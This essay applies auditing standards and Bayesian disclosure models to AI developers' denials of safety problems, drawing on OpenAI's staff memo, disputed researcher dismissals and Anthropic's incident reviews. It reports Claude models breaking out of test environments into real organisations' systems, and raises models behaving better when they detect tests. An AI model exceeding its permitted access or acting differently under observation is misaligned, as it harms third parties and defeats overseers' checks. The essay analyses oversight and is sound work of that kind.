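# What a negative assurance about an AI lab's safety practices should be worth

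## What a negative assurance is and what AI developers say

In November 2023, a day after OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap sent the staff a memo about the reasons. Lightcap wrote that the board's decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. The news site Axios printed the whole memo in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says*. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and is one of a few companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies often have to explain events that an outsider could take for a sign of danger, such as a dismissal, a delay or a break-in by a model under test. Their explanations often include a statement like Lightcap's about what the event was not.

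Auditors have long made similar statements under stricter rules. A negative assurance is a statement that the people who examined something found nothing to suggest a problem. A positive assurance is a direct opinion that the thing meets stated criteria. A mechanic gives a negative assurance by saying "I looked at the brakes and noticed nothing wrong" and a positive one by saying "these brakes meet the legal standard." Auditors usually use the negative wording for limited assurance, the lower of two levels, and the positive wording for reasonable assurance, the high but not absolute level that an audit gives. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, gives a sample negative assurance stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement.

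The most exact definition of negative assurance is in a footnote to *AS 6101*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The standard governs comfort letters, which auditors write to the banks selling a company's securities. Under this definition, accountants state that, based on specified procedures, "nothing came to their attention" to make them think that specified matters fall short of a specified standard. Most of the statement's value depends on these three details. Without them, the reader learns only that some people are not aware of a problem.

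Even with all three in place, the regulator treats the resulting assurance as modest. Accountants who have done less than an audit can give "at the most, negative assurance", and the standard warns that the conditions they reported as absent "may prove to have existed".

Lightcap's sentence makes a stronger claim than any an accountant could sign based on the same work. Lightcap wrote "We can say definitively", which claims much more than having noticed nothing. The only procedure Lightcap mentioned was "multiple conversations with the board", and the memo gives no criteria for what would have counted as related to safety.

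### Who claims, who checks and who relies

An assurance engagement normally has three parties. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes them as the responsible party, which answers for what is being examined; the practitioner, who examines it and reports; and the users, who rely on the report. The responsible party, the users or both may hire the practitioner, so a company can pay for its own examination without disqualifying the result. But the practitioner must demonstrate independence no matter who pays.

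*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, makes the same separation in its definition. The practitioner gathers evidence to raise the confidence of users "other than the responsible party". The standard also distinguishes the underlying subject matter, the criteria, and the information that comes from applying the criteria to the subject matter. For an AI developer, the subject matter might be a year of test runs, the criteria a definition of "incident", and the information the sentence "there were three incidents". The practitioner checks whether applying the definition honestly to the test runs gives three. Leaving something out also counts as a misstatement.

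In a developer denial, meaning an AI developer's own statement that an event involved no safety issue, the first two parties are the same. The company whose conduct is in question defines what counts as a safety issue, looks for one and writes the statement. The statement may still be true, and the developer nearly always knows more than any outsider. But it is an assertion, which a practitioner would still have to examine, and a reader who treats it as assurance assumes an independent check that nobody has made.

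ICAEW notes that when a company plans to publish a report on its website, the practitioner may not know who will read it. It says practitioners should accept the work only if a typical user is identifiable, because otherwise they can't tell whether the criteria suit the reader's needs. A developer's post on social media has no typical user. An investor, a regulator, an employee wondering whether to raise a concern and a hospital that runs the model would each include different things in "safety".

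### Four things a developer can deny

Sorting denials by what the developer denies helps because evidence that would settle one kind can be almost useless for another.

| What the developer denies | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| A motive | "The decision was not about safety." | The decision-makers' minutes, messages and drafts from before the decision |
| An event | "No incident prompted this." | Monitoring logs, and proof that they covered the right systems |
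| A finding | "We found no evidence of misuse." | The coverage and method of the search, and its success on known cases |
| A failure of process | "No required review was skipped." | The written rule, and a dated record of each step |

Motives are the hardest to check. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said that its dismissal of three safety researchers was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers say the company put its corporate interests before safety. No one could tell from a monitoring log which account is true. The best evidence of a motive is what the decision-makers wrote to each other before they had anything to defend, and outsiders seldom see that.

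OpenAI did point to evidence. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company cites "a thorough investigation" that found violations of its policies on sensitive information. If the investigation was thorough and the violations were real, OpenAI had a ground for the dismissals, but that doesn't show it acted on that ground. To judge that, one would want to know, for instance, how it had treated other employees who broke the same rules.

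Even a complete file would not settle how to describe some dismissals. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, said the company told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. A manager and a researcher could read the same messages and sincerely disagree about whether such a dismissal was a matter of confidentiality or safety.

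Lightcap's memo was also limited because it relayed other people's motives. The board had made the decision, and Lightcap wrote that its announcement "took us all by surprise".

Evidence about an event is more mechanical. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out voluntary steps by the company, including a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had not acted because of "any safety or security incidents", or because of a credible worry that one had taken place. Strictly read, this is a mixed case, because Amodei denied that an incident had caused the delay, and incidents could still have happened without affecting the schedule. To check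 the whole statement, a reader would need both the logs and the records of the people who set the schedule.

Logs help only if somebody reads them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations from test environments that Anthropic had believed were cut off from the internet. The earliest case dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known about the open connection, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Someone at Anthropic could therefore have honestly said in June that no such incident had taken place, and been wrong.

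"We found no evidence" is a claim about a search, so the reader has to judge the search. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search, for speed, and had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and a scan of them revealed a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

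That statement is far more useful than a bare denial, mainly because a reader can see where it might fail. The first filter removed about 98% of the transcripts, so the search would have missed any case without the expected signs of internet access. One of the developer's own models read the rest. The search did find the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it catches similar cases, but there were only four and they resembled each other (all came from tests built by the same partner). The statement also covers only incidents of "similar or worse severity", so it doesn't rule out milder ones.

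A statement that a developer found no problem can also seem more reassuring when quoted without its context. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that, in evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling (software that seals off a test environment), "we found no examples" of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. The next sentence reports that models had used various misconfigurations, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

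Process is probably the easiest of the four to audit. Developers also make this claim in positive form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refers to safety tests "conducted in line with the commitments" in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rulebook. An outsider with access could list what the policy required before release and ask for a dated record of each item. But a claim like "no required review was skipped" is weakened by the fact that the developer wrote the requirements, and vague or undemanding ones are easy to meet.

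### What the statements leave open

Whatever the developer denies, a short denial leaves the same six questions unanswered.

1. What counts as a safety issue? Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Anthropic's own assessment dealt with four. The two figures need not conflict, since Anthropic was counting only cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real third party's systems, but they show how much room the word "incident" has in it. A developer can close the gap by defining its terms. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It then excluded threats in which people's deliberate misuse plays the central part, and also lesser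 faults such as sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. One can dispute that argument, because one knows what it is about. Comfort letters face the same problem, and the PCAOB's *AS 6101 ARM Amendment* deals with it by a ban: accountants should not state generally that "nothing else has come to their attention" of interest to the bank, because they cannot know in advance what would interest it. "Not about safety" is a general statement of much the same kind.

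2. Who looked? The answer might be the people whose conduct is in question, colleagues who report to them, a law firm, an outside evaluator or the developer's own model. Competence matters here as well as independence. An outside lawyer may be free of any stake in the answer and still be unable to read a training log.

3. Where did they look, and how? Accountants writing comfort letters may not use terms such as "limited review", "check" or "test" for their work unless they also describe the procedures behind the words. "A thorough investigation" would fail that rule. The phrase could cover months of forensic work on company accounts or two interviews and a search of one mailbox.

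4. Over what period? When a bank has not given the usual confirmation of its own checks, accountants may write only a more restricted letter, which must disclaim any duty to update it for events after a cutoff date. Developers rarely put a date on a denial, and people go on quoting it long after the facts have moved. Lightcap wrote a day after the board's announcement, while talks with the board were, by the memo's own account, still going on.

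5. What could they not see? Auditors call a restriction on their work a scope limitation. Under the standard in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, a practitioner must normally turn down the work if the client's restrictions would make any conclusion impossible. A developer that examines itself has no client to refuse, and its blind spots may be ones it does not know about, as with the transcripts that Anthropic missed in July.

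6. Who answers for an error? A comfort letter comes from a firm with professional duties, and its text marks out how far the firm's responsibility goes and who may use the letter. The denials above came in a staff memo, a post on X and an essay on a chief executive's personal website. Sometimes the developer corrects itself. Anthropic had suggested in July that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, and the company later wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" on the basis of Claude's own stated reasoning. That correction came after a longer investigation of Anthropic's own, and readers of the July statement could not have counted on one.

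## How much a denial should change a reader's belief

Suppose a reader hears that an AI company has dismissed a safety researcher, and thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety problem lies behind the dismissal. The company then says the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. How far the reader should lower the 30% depends on how often companies in this position would issue such a denial if there were a problem, compared with if there were none. If they would issue it equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 30%, however firmly the denial is worded.

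Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest with odds (a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7):

odds after the denial = odds before × P(denial given a problem) / P(denial given no problem)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used such ratios to define "good news" for economists. News is neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth, and good if it becomes more likely as the truth gets better. One of Milgrom's examples of good news is a period without failure in a system with an unknown failure rate. A company's statement that there was no failure is weaker evidence, because the company chooses whether to make it.

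### Missing a problem and hiding one

A company with a problem can end up denying it in two ways. It may have failed to find the problem, in which case it issues the same sincere denial as a company with nothing wrong. Or it may have found the problem and denied it anyway. Three numbers cover both:

- a is the chance that a company that knows of no problem issues a denial (it might also just decline to comment).
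- d is the detection rate, the chance that the company's inquiry finds a problem that exists.
- f is the false-denial rate, the chance that the company denies a problem it has found.

With probability 1 − d the inquiry misses the problem, and the company then issues a denial with probability a. With probability d the inquiry finds it, and the company issues a denial with probability f. So

P(denial given a problem) = (1 − d)a + df

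An innocent company issues a denial with probability a. Dividing the probability of a denial from a company with a problem by the probability of one from an innocent company gives a likelihood ratio of 1 − d(1 − f/a). The table shows how a denial changes the belief of a reader who initially puts the chance of a problem at 30%, if companies that know of no problem deny 90% of the time (a = 0.9).

| Search and candour | d | f | Chance of a denial if there is a problem | Reader's belief after the denial |
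|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow search, doubtful candour | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 28% |
| Shallow search, high candour | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 26% |
| Deep search, no candour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 30% |
| Deep search, high candour | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 6% |

To be strong evidence, a denial needs both a good search and an honest company behind it, because the formula multiplies the two. If the search is shallow, cutting the share of findings the company denies from half to a twentieth lowers the reader's probability of a problem only from 28% to 26%. Even perfect honesty (f = 0) would hardly lower it further, because the ratio would still be 1 − d. Public arguments over a denial tend to be about whether the executives are honest, but their honesty makes little difference when the search was shallow.

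A denial can even be evidence of a problem, because companies with nothing wrong often don't answer accusations. If only 40% of them issue a denial, while 80% of companies that have found a problem do, then a denial after a deep search (d = 0.9) should raise the reader's estimate of the probability of a problem from 30% to 45%.

The weak point of a denial depends on what the company denies. People who made a decision know their own motives without searching much, so when a company denies a motive, d is close to 1 and the denial's value depends almost entirely on f. Lightcap's memo was an exception because it relayed the board's motives. When a company denies an event inside a computer system, the weak point is usually d. If Anthropic had issued an honest denial in June 2026, before it knew of the break-ins, the detection rate would have been close to zero.

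Nobody can measure f precisely for a particular company, and readers will disagree about it. The search is easier to examine. The ratio can never fall below 1 − d, so a reader who learns that an inquiry would have caught only a fifth of problems can give the denial little weight without deciding whether the company is honest. For the same reason, repeating a denial adds nothing unless somebody has searched again in a way that could catch what the earlier search missed.

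### What a search that found nothing can support

Surgeons have long had to interpret searches that find nothing, because they often report a series of operations without a disaster. If each of n independent trials has a chance r of showing some event, the chance that none shows it is (1 − r)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. This rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is above 30.

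Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied this "rule of three" to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series had reported a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

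By the same rule, after 300 clean test runs of an AI model, a developer can say with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1% of runs. To say "fewer than one in a million", it would need three million clean runs. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs would miss it nine times out of ten, and users would then see it about ten times in every million uses.

The bound is a worst case, not an estimate. Drug regulators ask for the rule of three when a trial never showed a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the official frequency may then be higher than the real one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object more generally that using upper bounds in later decisions can backfire. Bayesian methods that assume no prior knowledge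 do not solve this, because there are several ways to represent that assumption and they give different results. After 20 clean trials, one standard choice (all rates equally likely) gives an expected rate of 4.5% and another (the Jeffreys prior) gives 2.4%. Winkler and his colleagues advise including whatever one does know, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". If similar models have misbehaved in 1% of runs, 20 clean runs of a new model should hardly change a reader's belief about its rate.

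All these figures assume that trials are independent, but test runs of an AI system often aren't. Suppose a developer checks for open internet connections in 10,000 runs across 20 test environments and finds none. All the runs in one environment share the same network setup, so the developer has made only 20 independent observations. The upper bound on the share of faulty environments is therefore 14%, rather than 0.03%, and another 10,000 runs in the same environments would not lower it. Shared faults are a realistic worry, since the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 all came from tests built by the same partner. The trials also have to resemble the situations the reader cares about. If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves better in tests, a clean test record gives no bound on how often it misbehaves in real use.

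If monitoring catches only a share c of the events that happen, the bound becomes 3/(cn). With c at 20%, 3,000 clean runs support a limit of 0.5% rather than 0.1%. The bound grows as c shrinks, and once it passes 100% it rules nothing out. If nobody looked for a problem and it would not have come to light otherwise, c is zero and no number of clean runs gives a bound.

Evidence from medicine indicates that c varies a great deal. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, report that active surveillance and checklists turn up substantially more adverse events than passive methods do. A drug can therefore look safer than its rival only because its makers asked patients fewer questions. Loke and colleagues tell reviewers to ask how the investigators collected their data and how rigorous the methods were.

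A developer can measure its own search by planting known problems and counting how many the search finds. If it finds them all, the rule of three can be applied to the miss rate. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again. If those had been four independent tests, the 95% lower limit on the detection rate would be 0.05^(1/4), or 47%, so the result is compatible with a search that misses half of such cases. To support a detection rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the search would have to find all of 59 planted cases. Audit procedures can also raise the detection rate.

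A company that publishes everything it finds can still choose how to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who must by law report the full results of an investigation truthfully but decides what the investigation will be. The judge starts out thinking that 30% of defendants are guilty, reasons correctly from the results, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half the people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, so 60% of defendants are convicted although only 30% are guilty.

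A developer could do much the same with a reader whose belief starts at 30% and who will drop the matter at 20%. If the developer always publishes its result truthfully, a clean result from a search with a 42% detection rate is enough to lower the reader's belief to 20%. That search comes back clean 87.5% of the time, compared with 70% for a perfect search, so even an entirely truthful developer has a reason to stop looking early.

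### Why silence should be bad news, and often isn't

A company can also say nothing, but two papers from 1981 concluded that this should hardly ever work. In Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a seller has a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can be as vague as they like, but can't lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

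*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, illustrates the reasoning with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their averages, an observer will assume a silent student has a 2.9, the average of the rest. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by disclosing. Once they do, the observer's estimate for a silent student falls to 2.45, and the process continues until only the worst student can gain by keeping quiet. Economists call this unravelling. In Milgrom's version, a salesman may conceal facts but not misstate them, and the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase.

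If this argument held for AI developers, a denial would hardly be needed. A company that could show it had had no incident would do so, and readers would assume the worst of the others. But the argument requires claims that somebody can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. "Not about safety" is unclear in the same way. Readers also have to be able to tell when a company is holding something back. Milgrom admits that buyers in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is about the hardest thing to verify in a real company.

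Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that every fact left out is no better than the worst one reported. A reader can reasonably apply the same assumption to a developer's post that lists three reassuring details about an incident.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business itself. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager knows anything. Some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one of them by staying silent.

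The effect can be large. In the apple example, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If there is also an even chance that the seller never counted, sellers who know of fewer than about 41 apples will keep quiet, and buyers will value a silent seller's box as if it held 41. This is reasonable, because there is a 71% chance that a silent seller never counted, and those boxes hold 50 apples on average. A seller who knows of only five apples gains a lot by keeping quiet. If only one seller in ten fails to count, buyers will value a silent seller's box as if it held about 24.

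Silence hurts a company less when the company plausibly doesn't know the answer. If everyone knows that a developer keeps complete logs and reads them, it can't pass off its silence as ignorance. Patchy logs make that excuse believable, which gives a developer less reason to improve them.

Later events can reveal that such a silence was deliberate. In Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as people feared. The investors can then work out that the managers had been withholding it. A developer that answers a leak within the hour with detailed figures probably had them before the leak.

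### When lying costs nothing

Grossman's apple seller can't lie, but the sender in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) can say anything without penalty, and the receiver can't check it. The receiver can still learn something from what the sender says, but the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

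In the standard example, the truth is equally likely to be any value between 0 (dangerous) and 1 (safe), and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to exceed the truth by b. Suppose the sender says "dangerous" when the truth is below x and "safe" when it is above x. The receiver will then estimate x/2 after "dangerous" and (1 + x)/2 after "safe", the midpoints of the two ranges. When the truth is exactly x, the sender must be indifferent between the messages, so the sender's preferred estimate, x + b, must lie halfway between the receiver's two estimates. This gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

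When b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, so "safe" means anything from 0.3 to 1. The receiver learns something, but much less than they would if "safe" had its ordinary meaning. When b is 0.02, the sender could use as many as five grades. When b is 0.25 or more, the boundary disappears, and the receiver should ignore whatever the sender says.

A one-line public denial looks a lot like that last case. A company under suspicion usually wants readers to believe there is no problem, whether or not there is one. If lying had no consequences for the company, it would be as likely to deny a problem it had found as one that didn't exist. Then f would equal a and the likelihood ratio would be 1, as with the deep search with no candour in the table. The same company may be worth believing when it talks to someone whose interests are closer to its own. For example, a developer that tells a customer which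 systems to repair after a break-in generally wants the customer to repair the right ones.

Most companies face some cost for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model, for instance a penalty if a random audit exposes the lie. When the cost is very high, senders come close to telling the truth. When it is near zero, many send the same highly exaggerated message. In between, almost all senders exaggerate and the receiver discounts what they say, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than they were. This could be a problem for a developer that reports "two minor issues" while its competitors all report none.

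A false flat denial gains the company G if it is believed, but it comes to light with probability q, and exposure then causes a loss of L. The company benefits from lying, on average, only if G is greater than qL. The stakes differ from case to case, so f is roughly the share of cases where G exceeds qL, and raising either q or L lowers f. L includes penalties under securities law and the harm done when customers and staff stop trusting the company.

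However, Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds that raising the damages for withholding information makes sellers disclose less under a wide range of conditions. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller is found to have withheld information will pay more for an asset sold without disclosure, which gives sellers more reason to stay silent. The result holds only while the expected damages are smaller than the buyer's overpayment, and it applies to silence, not false statements.

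A penalty for denying known problems has a different weakness, because a company can escape it by not finding out about them. Suppose a new law cuts f from 0.5 to 0.05, and a company responds by cutting its detection rate from 0.9 to 0.2. Before the law, its denial would have lowered a reader's belief in a problem from 30% to 20%. Afterwards, the denial lowers it only to 26%, so it is worth less even though the company lies less. Any rule against false denials therefore needs to be paired with some requirement to search for problems.

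### The price of "no comment"

When a company is known for honest denials, its failure to issue one is evidence of a problem. The company with the deep search and high candour, whose denial lowers the reader's belief that there is a problem to 6%, stays silent 10% of the time when it has no problem and 86.5% of the time when it has one. A "no comment" from this company should therefore raise the reader's belief from 30% to 79%. A "no comment" from the company with the shallow search and doubtful candour would raise it only to 44%.

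An honest company can make its silence less revealing by sometimes refusing to comment when it has nothing to hide. If it issues a denial in only half of those cases, a denial still lowers the reader's belief to 8%, but silence now raises it only to 44%. The company has to keep doing this even when a denial would be true, easy and good for the share price, and few companies will. If a company has answered every question about its safety except the latest, readers can more or less infer the answer to that one.

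## What auditing standards require for limited and reasonable assurance

Readers of a developer's denial can rarely tell how good the search behind it was, and readers of company accounts have the same difficulty. Auditing standards reduce it by recognising only two levels of assurance and requiring the practitioner to state which one a report gives. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards, and the PCAOB writes those for companies that sell securities in the United States.

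The applicable standard depends on the subject and on who does the work. The IAASB's *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* covers reviews of a company's financial statements by practitioners who are not its auditor. ISRE 2410 applies when the company's own auditor reviews interim figures, such as quarterly results, and its American counterpart is AS 4105. The IAASB is seeking comments on a new version of ISRE 2410 through its *Proposed ISRE 2410 (Revised) Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). According to The Accountant, this is the first full-scale revision since 2005. Sustainability reports have a new standard, ISSA 5000, which applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025).

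The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 covers assurance engagements that other standards don't. A claim about an AI company's safety reviews would normally fall under ISAE 3000, unless the company put it in a sustainability report.

### The two levels

Both levels require the practitioner to limit engagement risk, the risk of giving a wrong conclusion about information that contains a material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is important enough to affect a reader's decision. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce this risk to an "acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the practitioner may accept more risk, but the assurance must still be "meaningful", which ISAE 3000 defines as likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential".

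| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptable, but higher than for reasonable assurance | Acceptably low |
| Knowledge of the company | Enough to see where a material misstatement is likely | Enough to assess the risks, including whether the relevant internal controls exist and make sense |
| Evidence | Often mainly questions and comparisons, with fewer items examined | More items and more kinds of evidence, including tests of any controls the practitioner relies on |
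| Conclusion | Whether anything came to the practitioner's attention that suggests a material misstatement | An opinion that the information meets the criteria in all material respects |

Under ISAE 3000, limited assurance can range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, so two reports with identically worded conclusions may rest on very different amounts of work. The practitioner must therefore summarise the procedures in the report, and must add that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Readers need the summary of procedures as well as the conclusion to tell a strong limited assurance report from a weak one.

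The practitioner decides how much assurance is meaningful in a given case. Readers need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences for them, and sometimes only reasonable assurance is enough. But the practitioner may also consider whether readers expect a quick and cheap answer, which would favor less assurance. For a claim about whether a developer checked a model for dangerous capabilities, the consequences of a wrong conclusion should probably matter more than speed and cost, even if the developer has a launch date to meet.

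### What a review leaves out

AS 4105, in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, shows how little work limited assurance can involve. Under this standard, a review of quarterly figures consists mainly of asking people questions (inquiry) and comparing numbers that ought to be related (analytical procedures). If revenue doubled while shipments stayed flat, the accountant asks a manager why. The accountant must consider whether the answer is reasonable and fits what else they know, but doesn't ordinarily have to check it against other evidence. A review doesn't require the accountant to test the records by inspection, seek confirmation from outsiders or test the company's controls.

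In a review, the accountant reads the minutes of board and committee meetings and obtains evidence that the figures agree with the accounting records. The accountant also asks managers whether they know of any suspected fraud, or of any allegations of fraud from employees, former employees, regulators or short sellers. A similar review of an AI developer would include asking managers whether anyone had complained that the company skipped a safety test. The weakness is that the managers who answer may be the people the complaint was about.

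Under the PCAOB's rules on evidence, asking company staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. The auditor also inspects documents, watches staff at work, writes to outside parties for confirmation, and independently repeats calculations and controls. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than from inside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand. Collecting more of the same poor evidence doesn't make up for its quality. For example, if ten managers all heard from the same colleague that a test took place, their statements are not much better as evidence than one manager's.

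A review report is worded differently from an audit report. In the model review report in the PCAOB's *AS 4105 ARM Amendment*, the accountants write that "we are not aware of any material modifications that should be made". They then describe their procedures, note that a review is much narrower than an audit, and decline to express an opinion on the statements as a whole. Every page of the figures should be labeled unaudited.

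Limited assurance on other subjects can involve more extensive work than this. ISAE 3000 allows the practitioner to rely on inquiry and comparisons, but they may also examine files or test controls. Some procedures required only for reasonable assurance may also suit a limited engagement.

### The audit risk model

Auditors decide how hard to look by asking how likely a misstatement is in the first place. The usual formula is

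audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the practitioner's procedures would then miss it, so it equals one minus the detection rate. The practitioner can directly influence only detection risk, by doing more or better work.

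Suppose inherent risk is 80% and control risk is 50%. Before the auditor does anything, the chance of a material misstatement is 80% × 50% = 40%. If the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, detection risk can be at most 5% / 40% = 12.5%. If an audit risk of 20% is acceptable, detection risk can be as high as 50%.

| Target audit risk | Detection risk allowed | Detection rate needed | Chance of a misstatement after a clean report |
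|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.125 | 87.5% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |

The last column differs from the first because audit risk is the chance that a misstatement exists *and* the auditor misses it. A reader holding a clean report wants to know how often clean reports are wrong. Out of 1,000 such claims, 400 contain a misstatement. With a detection risk of 0.125, the auditor misses 50 of them and also gives clean reports on the 600 sound claims, so 50 of 650 clean reports are wrong. With a detection risk of 0.5, 200 of 800 are wrong. (This assumes that auditors report everything they find and raise no false alarms.)

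The 5% and 20% are illustrations, because the standards fix no percentages. The PCAOB asks for an "appropriately low level" of audit risk and calls that risk "a function of" its components, without requiring auditors to multiply them. Under ISAE 3000, the level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", and practitioners use professional judgment to weigh the risks. Readers therefore can't infer a detection rate of 50% from a limited assurance report. The formula still helps show what a practitioner's choices imply.

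One such choice is the control risk. Setting it at 0.5 assumes that the company catches half its own errors. In an audit, the PCAOB allows that assumption only if the auditor has tested the controls. Practitioners giving limited assurance often don't test them. If they assume the controls catch nothing, control risk is 1, and even the 20% target requires a detection risk of 0.25. Their own checks must then catch three in four misstatements, which is more than they would need to catch if they could rely on the controls.

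The formula can also allow a practitioner to do no testing. With an inherent risk of 0.1 and a control risk of 0.5, audit risk is already 5% before any work, so detection risk could be 1. According to XRB, New Zealand's standard setter, the final text of ISSA 5000 requires practitioners to consider testing material disclosures directly even where the assessed risk is low, but only for reasonable assurance. A developer confident in its own safety culture would tend to set inherent risk low, so someone else should choose that number.

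### Before the work starts

ISAE 3000 sets conditions for accepting an engagement to examine a company's claim. The criteria for judging the claim must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. The practitioner must expect to get the evidence needed for a conclusion, and must have no reason to doubt that they can meet the independence and competence requirements. If a condition isn't met and the company won't fix the problem, the practitioner must normally decline.

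Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance. A developer therefore can't get assurance on the statement "this was not about safety" by asking for a cheaper, limited assurance engagement. It can, however, narrow the subject. If nobody can define "safe" but the developer's policy lists the tests it must run, a practitioner could report on whether the developer ran them, and might need to make clear that the report covers nothing else.

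Independence requires both an unbiased state of mind and the appearance of one. The ethics code that practitioners follow lists five threats to it: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Self-review is easy to overlook at an AI company. An outside laboratory that designed a developer's safety tests would know them best, but it would be checking its own work if it later reported on whether they were adequate.

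The practitioner also asks the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant it knows about. This letter can't replace other evidence, but if the company doesn't sign it, a review under the PCAOB's AS 4105 is incomplete and the accountant can't issue a review report.

### When something does come to attention

"Nothing came to our attention" would be worth little if practitioners could ignore warning signs. A practitioner giving limited assurance who comes across a sign of a material misstatement must do additional work until they can conclude that a misstatement is unlikely or determine that it exists. In the PCAOB's example, an accountant who sees a large sale that looks doubtful should question senior marketing and accounting staff, read the contract, or do both. A review would not otherwise involve reading contracts.

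Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner may not agree to change the terms of an engagement without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before a change. Without these rules, a company could ask for reasonable assurance, learn that the practitioner had found a problem, and switch to a limited engagement that would probably have missed it.

What the practitioner reports depends on whether the claim is wrong or the evidence is missing:

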